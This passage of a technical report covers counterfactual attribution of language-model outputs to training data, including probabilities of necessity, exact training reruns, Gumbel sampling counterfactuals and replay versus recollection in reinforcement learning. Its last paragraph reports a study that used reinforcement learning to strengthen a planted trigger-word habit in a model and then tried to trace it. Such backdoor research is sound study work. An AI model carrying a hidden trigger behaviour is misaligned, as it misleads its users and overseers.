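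According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease. Without confounding, a doubled risk means that the probability of necessity is at least one half, which fits the legal standard of "more probable than not". For the page, the rate rises from 0.34 to 0.54, a factor of only 1.6, so the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 0.37, which doesn't meet the standard.

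With Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding, the lower limit is 0.37. Someone who ignored curation would reach a different conclusion, because the raw rates of 0.54 and 0.16 seem to put the limit at 0.70.

Knowing which kind of lab trained the model also helps. In strict labs the page triples the rate, from 0.1 to 0.3, so the lower limit is 0.67. In loose labs the lower limit is 0.33. "More probable than not" is therefore justified for a model from a strict lab but unproven for one from a loose lab, even though the page raises the rate by 20 percentage points in both.

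Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows that measured variables such as the curation policy can also narrow the range for the whole population. In this example they don't, and the pooled range stays at 0.37 to 1. If the rates in loose labs were instead 0.9 with the page and 0.7 without it, the pooled rates alone would give a range of 0.26 to 0.54, and treating the two kinds of lab separately would narrow it to 0.26 to 0.38.

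### Running both worlds

A doctor can't send a patient back to last Tuesday and withhold the drug. A developer can do something close to that with a training run. The graphs for a = 0 and a = 1 have the rest of the corpus, R, the seed, S, the prompt, Q, and the sampling draw, N, in common. If we write h for the program that turns weights into an answer, then

Y(1) = h(g(1, R, S), Q, N)

Y(0) = h(g(0, R, S), Q, N)

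A developer who kept the code, the data and the random numbers can compute both lines. The first should reproduce the answer the model actually gave, which checks that nothing is missing. The second is the answer it would have given without the page. The developer then has both values for this run and doesn't need to guess their joint distribution.

The developer doesn't need to repeat the whole run. If the page's place in the data order stays the same, the weights before that point are identical in both worlds, so the developer can restart training from a checkpoint saved just before the page, together with the optimizer's internal state. For a page in the last tenth of the data, this means repeating at most a tenth of the run.

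Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran an experiment of this kind. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch for 9,536 steps on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They used eight seeds with four runs each, and runs with the same seed started with the same weights and received the same data in the same order. At step 199, digital fingerprints of the weights showed that the four runs were identical to the last bit, even across two machines.

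At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch. The new row had 1,024 tokens. Of these, 830 were the same in every altered run, and the other 194 were one of three passages:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour and whose full name appears four times in the training data
- an invented account of a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, whose name never appears
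- random keyboard characters.

The fourth run for each seed, the "twin", kept its original row. After step 200, all four runs again read the same data.

To measure what a model had learned from an account, they compared its loss on that account with the loss of the run that had read the other account:

| Account | Effect 50 steps later | Effect at the end | Smallest detectable effect at the end |
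|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.0095 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.0093 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

The effects are in nats per token, so an effect of 0.04 means that the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average. Fifty steps after the change, the effect was positive for both accounts with all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no effect for either account.

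The last column gives the effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. If the effect of the pianist's account had stayed at 0.039, the experiment would probably have detected it, so the effect very likely faded. The evidence of fading is weaker for the drummer's account, because an effect of 0.044 could have lasted to the end of training without being detected.

Comparing each altered run with its untouched twin mixes the effect of the 194-token passage with the effect of the 830 tokens around it, because the twin read a completely different row. The altered runs had also drifted away from their twins in a similar way, whatever passage they had read. At the end of training, the largest of the nine differences between altered runs and twins was 0.0522 nats, on a passage the altered run had never seen, and it appeared with all eight seeds. Someone who compared the altered runs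 only with their twins could have mistaken this drift for a lasting memory of a passage.

Comparing the two accounts cancels the effects of the surrounding text and the shared drift, but it measures what a model learned from one passage rather than another in the same place. The twin shows what would have happened if the developer had not changed the row. The twin is the right comparison for a claim about leaving out a whole document, as long as nobody attributes the difference to one sentence in it.

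Individual models can also change when the average effect is near zero. For a given seed, the altered run and its twin are both finished models, so one can prompt both about the bridge and compare their outputs. The p-values describe how far a pattern extends to other seeds, so they don't make the comparison within one seed uncertain.

The finished models did differ. The average distance between the weights of an altered run and its twin was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises on a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The barrier between an altered run and its twin was only 3% of the barrier between runs with different seeds. They conclude that the changed row moved the model within one region of similar solutions, not into another.

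The distance hardly depended on the row's content. Random characters moved the weights as far as the accounts did, to within about 2%. The difference in training loss between an altered run and its twin was tiny ten steps after the change, grew about a hundredfold by around step 300, and then slowly declined.

This matters for claims about single answers. If a model is almost equally likely to answer "1931" and "1934", a change to any one of the 2.4 million rows in its training data might switch its answer. "It would not have answered '1931' without this page" could then be true of both the bridge page and an unrelated document, such as a soup recipe. Speck and Shepard didn't test individual answers, so how often this happens is unknown. Such a claim is informative only if changing unrelated documents usually leaves the answer unchanged, which a developer who can rerun the training can also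 check.

The experiment covers one model size, one corpus, one point in training and one pair of accounts. A page that appears later in training, or many times, could have a more lasting effect.

Reruns take a lot of compute, and Ilyas and Engstrom offer a method, MAGIC, for predicting what a rerun would produce. It keeps the seed and data order fixed and works backwards through the entire training run to find how a small change in each example's weight would affect a given prediction. They tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model.

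MAGIC needs a training program whose results change smoothly as the weights on the data change, and many standard programs must be modified first. It also needs access to the whole training run, so someone with only the finished model can't use it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) adds that each new prediction requires another pass backwards through training. A method that accurately forecasts the loss after 1% of the data is removed may still fail to predict whether a single page changes a particular answer.

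### Replaying the sampler

Even with both sets of weights in hand, a claim about one *output* also requires the same random draw in both worlds.

One solution uses the Gumbel-max method of sampling. A model gives every possible next token a score. The sampler adds a separate random number to each score, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Once the random numbers are fixed, the weights and the prompt determine the text, so one can save the numbers and reuse them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses them with a changed prompt to produce altered versions of student writing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for two Llama models of different sizes to compare them.

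What if nobody saved the noise? Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to reconstruct noise that fits a text the model has already produced. For each token in the text:

1. Draw a plausible winning total for the token that the model chose.
2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, keeping each of them below the winner.
3. Subtract the original model's scores, which leaves the noise.
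4. Add this noise to the second model's scores and pick the highest total.

If the new text is longer than the original, the extra tokens get fresh noise. Many noise values fit the same original text, so repeating the procedure can give different samples of what the second model might have produced, whereas using saved noise gives only one text.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of editing a model. They used a technique called MEMIT to change GPT2-XL's weights so that one edited version would place the Louvre in Rome and another would place koalas in New Zealand. They also steered models' internal activations towards honesty or a different gender, and compared LLaMA3-8b with a version trained to follow instructions. For each pair of models, they gave the original model the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, collected 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens,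 and generated the counterfactual of each.

Sentences unrelated to the Louvre should have stayed the same after the edit, but even MEMIT, the most precise technique, produced counterfactuals that differed from the originals by an edit distance of about 10–15%. In one instruction-tuning counterfactual, an Egyptian described as a weightlifter in the original became a squash player. Changing one token alters the context for every token after it, so the texts diverge.

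They also tried 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the same noise, the edited model placed it in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and kept it in Paris in the other 45.4%. Other details also changed. For example, one sentence said the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and its counterfactual said it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

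In these experiments, the researchers changed a finished model, not its training data. The same procedure would work for the bridge if someone had already trained a second model without the page. The procedure links the sampling in the two worlds, but it doesn't produce the second model's weights.

The result also depends on the method of sampling. Suppose removing the page leaves the probability of "1931" unchanged and shifts the others:

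| Answer | With the page | Without the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1931 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1934 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Another common way to sample is to lay the answers end to end on a line of length 1 and choose the one on which a single random number lands. If the answers are in date order, "1931" covers the stretch from 0.1 to 0.5 with the page, and from 0.5 to 0.9 without it. These stretches don't overlap, so with the same random number every "1931" would have become a "1929". If "1931" comes first in the list instead, it covers 0 to 0.4 with or without the page, and no answer of "1931" would have changed. With Gumbel-max, 29% of them would have changed. All three samplers produce each answer equally often, so you couldn't tell which one is in use from any amount of output from the two models.

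Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactuals depend on this choice, and give two reasons for preferring Gumbel-max. The first is that it has counterfactual stability, which means that the output can switch to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that picks token A when A's probability is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. If A's probability rises to 0.7, the model must still pick A. But other methods are stable too. The second reason is that Gumbel noise is the only kind that reproduces a language model's probabilities, assuming the sampler adds independent noise from a common distribution to each score. This assumption comes from a 1927 theory of how people choose, and Ravfogel and colleagues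 describe their use of it as an appeal to precedent.

With only two possible answers, Gumbel-max gives the same result as a shared draw. If all the randomness in the labs example came from sampling, Gumbel-max would therefore put the probability of necessity at 0.37, the bottom of the range. Someone who wants to minimise the page's role has a reason to prefer this method, and should say that they chose it.

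### Known programs and chosen links

Richardson and Robins, as well as Shpitser and colleagues, object that no experiment can test cross-world assumptions. This is hard to dispute for patients, but the objection doesn't apply to a training run that a developer can repeat exactly, because the developer can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same seed. By repeating this with many seeds, the developer could fill in the table of four kinds of model by counting how many of each occur.

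This makes the answer a plain fact, with no choice of link, but only for one particular program. Suppose two labs' programs differ in a single line. The first uses the seed as it stands, so it keeps the same initial weights when a page is removed from the corpus. The second adds the number of documents in the corpus to the seed, so removing a page gives the run an entirely new set of random numbers, including those that set the initial weights. With any given corpus, both programs produce "1931" equally often over many seeds. Yet the two labs could train identical models on the full corpus and get different answers when they rerun without the page, and neither would have made a mistake.

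Keeping the seed fixed also differs from sharing the draw in the table. A seed expands into millions of numbers that affect training in complicated ways, and nothing guarantees that models stop answering "1931" in the order that a single U would impose. The share of answers that depend on the page could be anywhere between 0.37 and 1, and finding it would require running the pairs.

The program that produced a model is the right basis for answering a literal question about that model. But a result that changes with one line of seed-handling code is a poor basis for judging anything broader, such as how much credit a page's author deserves. It would be better to report how often the answer changes over many seeds, and how often it changes when the developer removes an unrelated page.

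Most people asking about a large model can't rerun it because they don't have the data or the seed, and a developer who has both may not be willing to pay for the run. Without a rerun, the objection that cross-world claims are untestable holds in full for that model. An outsider can still give a range, but only with good estimates of both rates, p₁ and p₀. Tian and Pearl show that observational data alone, with no information about the effect of the treatment, put no limits on the probability of necessity. An outsider who knows only that the page was in the data and that the model answered "1931" therefore can't rule out any value from 0 to 1. A single figure such as 0.63 is acceptable if it is stated with the assumption behind it, that the draws are independent. That assumption is less natural for software than for nature, because a program's "random" numbers come from a seed that somebody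 could have written down.

A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Watson and Beckers discuss a medical trial in which 49% of treated patients recover and 21% of untreated ones do. The trial alone shows only that the drug harms between 0% and 21% of patients, where harm means that they would have recovered only without it. Suppose a doctor will prescribe the drug only if it helps more than three times as many people as it harms, which here means harming fewer than 14%. The trial doesn't settle this, but in their example, observational data together with the assumption that the drug never lowers anyone's probability of recovery lower the upper limit to 11.5%, so the doctor can prescribe it without knowing the exact figure.

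Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn think that the doctor should just look at the average effect. A developer deciding whether to include local history pages in the next model can do the same, without cross-world claims. The argument is less helpful to someone complaining about an answer a model has already given. They want to know whether that answer depended on the page, and if the limits are 0.37 and 1, the evidence doesn't show whether it probably did.

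## When the model shapes its later training data

So far, a model's own output has played no part in its training. But after pretraining, developers often train a model on text it generates. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch. Leaving out an early document can therefore change what the model generates, and so what it learns from later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution methods designed for fixed datasets don't account for this circular dependence.

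### Two stages on a graph

Let A₁ be 1 if the first stage of training includes the bridge page, and let θ₁ be the weights after that stage. The model then generates scored answers, D₂, and a second stage of training on them produces the final weights, θ₂. Leaving out the seed and other causes, the graph is

A₁ → θ₁, θ₁ → D₂, θ₁ → θ₂, D₂ → θ₂, θ₂ → Y

Splitting only A₁ gives

A₁ ‖ a₁ → θ₁(a₁) → D₂(a₁) → θ₂(a₁) → Y(a₁)

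together with θ₁(a₁) → θ₂(a₁). The later data carry the label a₁, so a model trained without the page generates its own answers and learns from those. This is recollection. With a fixed corpus there would be no arrow from θ₁ to D₂, and D₂ would keep its plain name.

Splitting D₂ as well gives

A₁ ‖ a₁ → θ₁(a₁) → D₂(a₁) ‖ d₂ → θ₂(a₁, d₂) → Y(a₁, d₂)

together with θ₁(a₁) → θ₂(a₁, d₂). The model still generates D₂(a₁), but the developer discards it and trains on d₂ instead. If d₂ is the log of the actual run, this is replay.

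The word-count model shows how different the results can be. Its base corpus has "1931" three times and "1934" four times, and the bridge page adds two mentions of "1931". Suppose after this first stage the model answers ten practice questions about the bridge, always with its top answer. The grader accepts any date, and each accepted answer adds one to that date's count.

| Run | Count of "1931" | Count of "1934" | Probability of "1931" |
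|---|---|---|---|
| With the page | 5 + 10 = 15 | 4 | 0.789 |
| Without the page, replay | 3 + 10 = 13 | 4 | 0.765 |
| Without the page, recollection | 3 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 0.176 |

The page's effect is 0.025 under replay and 0.613 under recollection. In the replay, the model never trains on the page, but it does train on ten answers that contain "1931" only because another version of the model had trained on the page.

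### Replay as a nested counterfactual

In a run that had the page, the later data took the value D₂(1). Replaying that run without the page gives Y(0, D₂(1)), the output of a model trained without the page but on the later data from the world that had it. The graph for a₁ = 0 contains D₂(0) but not D₂(1), so no single-world graph contains this quantity.

It has the same form as Y(1, M(0)) in the earlier smoking example, with the later data in place of blood pressure, M. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call the average effect of such a change the pure (or natural) direct effect. For removing the page under replay, it is

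E[Y(0, D₂(1))] − E[Y(1)]

This reading of replay is original to this report.

A developer can avoid mixing worlds by choosing the later data in advance. For example, they could train both models on the same human-written answers, d₂, and compare Y(1, d₂) with Y(0, d₂).

Robins and colleagues explain that observing a nested counterfactual in a patient would mean giving one treatment, recording M, and then giving the same patient the other treatment with M held at the recorded value. This is rarely possible. Replay has a further difficulty, because both routes from the page to the answer begin with the arrow A₁ → θ₁, so replay needs θ₁(1) to generate the data and θ₁(0) to learn from them. A general result in Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) implies that the distribution of observed data doesn't identify such a quantity, even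 if we accept Pearl's assumption of independent errors.

A developer can still compute it, because a training program can run twice with the same seed. The developer takes D₂(1) from the log of the actual run, reruns the first stage without the page to get θ₁(0), and trains those weights on the log to get the replayed model. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as another case where one might be able to construct a unit's responses in two worlds.

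The log has to contain the data themselves. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied a language model whose training logs stored only hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the text. To analyse individual rollouts (the model's answers), Nautiyal had to generate new ones from a saved checkpoint.

Replay can also be an ordinary intervention if the developer uses two models. The developer could train one model with the page and another without it, then train the second on answers generated by the first. The graph would have a separate inclusion variable for each model, and the outcome would involve only one world. Robins and colleagues treat smoking in a similar way, by separating nicotine from the other substances in a cigarette. If nicotine affects heart disease only through blood pressure, and the other substances don't affect blood pressure, a trial of nicotine-free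 cigarettes can measure the direct effect without mixing worlds.

### Weighting one interaction

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, compares replay and recollection in a general model of learning. In round t, a learner in state θₜ has an interaction zₜ, such as a prompt with an answer and a score. It then updates its state:

θₜ₊₁ = Uₜ(θₜ, zₜ, wₜ)

The weight wₜ is normally 1. To study one interaction, Rege changes its weight to 1 + ε and leaves the others at 1. With ε = −1, the interaction still takes place, but the learner doesn't update on it, as with a masked document. The treatment applies to a particular occurrence rather than to a text, since the same answer could have different effects early and late in training.

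Let h be everything that happened up to and including round t, c a possible continuation, and F a measure of the final model. Write θᵋ(h, c) for the final state after learning from h and c with the changed weight. The replay effect is

F(θᵋ(h, c)) − F(θ⁰(h, c))

The interventional effect lets the changed learner collect new data:

Σ_c Qᵋ(c | h) · F(θᵋ(h, c)) − Σ_c Q⁰(c | h) · F(θ⁰(h, c))

where Qᵋ(c | h) is the probability of continuation c. This is recollection averaged over the randomness in the later data, so it doesn't describe one finished model. A developer could recollect for a single run by also reusing its random numbers.

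Rege conditions on exactly h because conditioning on less than h would not single out the interaction that actually took place, and conditioning on the whole log would fix the later data and turn the interventional effect into replay.

For small changes in weight, Rege defines each "influence" as the slope of the effect at ε = 0. The product rule then gives

interventional influence = E[replay influence | h] + Σ_c Q̇(c | h) · F(θ⁰(h, c))

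where Q̇(c | h) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with ε. The sum on the right is a correction for the change in later data. The probabilities always add up to one, so the rates add up to zero, and the correction vanishes if every continuation leads to the same final score. It also vanishes if the later data don't depend on the learner, as in ordinary pretraining. Average replay then gives the full answer.

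### Why more replay doesn't help

Rege proves that a researcher cannot, in general, recover the correction by running replays, even if they know the original probability of every continuation and the result of replaying each one with every possible weight.

The proof uses a learner that interacts with its environment twice. The first interaction is always the same and leaves the learner in state ε. The second is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γε)) and 0 otherwise, where γ describes how the environment responds to the learner. The final score equals the second interaction.

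In the actual run ε = 0, so the second interaction is 1 with probability 0.5, whatever γ is. Replay fixes that interaction, which also fixes the score, so it gives the same results for every γ and can't distinguish environments that differ only in γ. But removing the first interaction sets ε to −1. The expected score then falls from 0.50 to 0.12 if γ = 2 and rises to 0.88 if γ = −2.

### A bandit with opposite signs

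Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Rege shows this with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of paying out. Let p be the learner's probability of choosing arm 1, and let η be the learning rate. If the learner chooses arm 1 and it pays, the log-odds of choosing arm 1 rise by η/p. If the learner chooses arm 0 and it pays, they fall by η/(1 − p). If the chosen arm doesn't pay, the log-odds stay the same. Dividing by the probability makes a win on a rarely chosen arm change the log-odds more.

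The learner starts with p = 1/4, chooses arm 1 and wins. With a learning rate of (log 3)/4, this win raises p to 1/2. Without it, p stays at 1/4. In the second round arm 1 always pays. Rege proves that the signs differ for any second learning rate above 1, provided that arm 0 pays almost always. We can take a rate of 1.5 and let arm 0 pay 95% of the time. The outcome is the final value of p:

| Second round | Probability after the first win | Probability without it | Final p after the first win | Final p without it |
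|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0 doesn't pay | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

In the original process, the average final p is 0.511. Replay combines the last column with the original probabilities, which gives 0.523. Recollection combines it with the new probabilities, which gives 0.288. So removing the first win raises the final p by 0.012 under replay and lowers it by 0.223 under recollection. Rege's influences, which measure the effect of giving the win slightly *more* weight, are −0.017 for replay and +0.225 for intervention.

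Replay goes wrong because it puts the learner in a situation it would rarely have reached. A learner with p = 1/4 would choose arm 1 a quarter of the time, but in the replays it chooses arm 1 half the time. Each win on arm 1 also raises its log-odds by 6 instead of 3. When the data is re-collected, the learner chooses arm 0 three quarters of the time and usually gets stuck there.

In Rege's informal explanation, the learner receives a reward of zero in the first round. This doesn't match the proof, because a reward of zero wouldn't change this learner.

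The example depends on large updates. For a bandit with small learning rates and a p that stays away from 0 and 1, Rege bounds the gap between the two influences by a quantity that shrinks with the square of the learning rate but grows with the number of remaining rounds. If the rate is constant, halving it and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound unchanged, so small updates alone don't make replay safe over many rounds.

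### When logged data are enough

In the bandit, we can calculate the result of recollection from the original process. The learner affects the later data only through its choice of arm, and we know the probability of each choice. Without the first win, the learner is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely to choose arm 1 and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely to choose arm 0. Weighting the replayed outcomes by these ratios gives

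0.5 × 0.500 × 0.993 + 1.5 × (0.475 × 0.043 + 0.025 × 0.250) = 0.288

which is the answer under recollection.

Rege proves that this works for a whole class of problems. Each interaction consists of a context, an action and a reward, and the learner's state affects only the action. Then

Qᵋ(c | h) = Λ(c) · Q⁰(c | h)

where Λ(c) multiplies together, over all the later rounds, the changed learner's probability of each action divided by the original learner's. The researcher must know the update rule and the action probabilities, and must be able to work out the final score from the same data. Overlap is also necessary. Any continuation that the changed learner could produce must have had some chance of occurring in the original process.

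Reinforcement learning for a language model can fit this description if the prompts come from a fixed list and the grader never changes, since the weights determine the probability of every answer. The prompts can also depend on earlier answers if the log includes them. The method fails if the environment responds to the model in an unknown way that the log doesn't record. For example, people might try the current model elsewhere and then send different prompts. Rege's example with γ also covers this case, because the second interaction could be a prompt or a reward.

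Even in the favourable class, identification assumes that we know the distribution of continuations, but one training run gives us only one continuation. The ratios also multiply over many rounds, so a few continuations could dominate the estimate. A developer who has a checkpoint from just after the interaction, with the interaction's update removed, may get a better estimate by generating new continuations from it.

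### Letting the data respond for a while

Full recollection can be resource-intensive, so Rege also defines a truncated version. For L rounds after the interaction, the changed learner collects its own data. After that, its data are drawn with the probabilities the original learner would have produced after the same history, but it keeps learning from them. Setting L to 0 gives average replay, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection.

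With T rounds in total, the error in the influence is at most

B · Σₛ Kₛ · Δₛ · (ρₜ₊₁ × … × ρₛ₋₁), for rounds s from t + L + 1 to T

Here B bounds how far the change in weight initially moves the learner, and each ρ bounds how much an update can magnify that difference. Kₛ bounds how strongly the data in round s respond to the difference, and Δₛ bounds how much the expected final score depends on what happens in that round.

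Suppose B · Kₛ · Δₛ is 0.1 in every round. If each update halves the difference, letting the data respond for five rounds keeps the error below 0.01. If updates leave the difference unchanged, each omitted round can add 0.1 to the error, so a short window can't guarantee that the error stays small. Real training can also magnify differences at first, as it did in Speck and Shepard's pretraining runs.

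### What existing methods measure

None of the earlier attribution methods that Rege compares lets all the later data respond to a change in the earlier data. Hu and colleagues developed theirs for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a model collects a buffer of records, trains on it for several steps, and then collects a new one. They score each record by how closely its gradient aligns with that of a target, such as the expected reward. The scores cover only one round, and that round's buffer is already fixed, so the question of collecting the data again doesn't arise. Rege interprets the method as a practical stand-in for the truncated effect with a small L.

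Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, do aim to estimate recollection. They define a record's effect as the change in the final model caused by removing the record from one training step and letting all later sampling respond. Their full estimator tracks how a small change affects both the later updates and the later data. A version that needs less compute leaves out the change in the data, so it estimates replay.

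They tested both versions on two simulated robots by removing random groups of 4,096 records and retraining with newly collected data. On the first robot, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.191 for the version that needs less computation and 0.192 for the full one. On the second, it was 0.218 for both. Changes in later data seem to have mattered little here, but the test covered only two rounds of training, and neither version predicted the effects well.

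The results were different for FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, where Liu and colleagues removed one record at a time. The correlation was 0.461 for the version that needs less compute and 0.687 for the full version. The first figure has a standard error of 0.161, so the size of the full version's advantage is uncertain. The learning rate was 50 times higher than for the robots, which fits Rege's result that replay works better with small updates. They do not establish when the change in later data becomes the larger part of the effect.

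Replay is appropriate for some purposes. Liu and colleagues also built a filter that finds harmful records, removes them and retrains on the remaining old ones. Because the retraining reuses existing data, the filter can reasonably use the replay estimate, which takes less compute. Training with the filter needed an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts to match ordinary training. But recollection is needed to estimate what the model would have become without a record if training had otherwise continued as usual.

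There is still little evidence from language models. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's planted habit of producing a nonsense word in response to a trigger. The model had 1.5 billion weights. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rollouts that had earned a bonus for the word reduced its frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. However, existing gradient-based methods did not reliably identify the responsible rollouts. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, did as well as or better than the best of these methods on two of the three seeds. For single rollouts, generating a fresh set of answers from the same checkpoint reversed one of the results.
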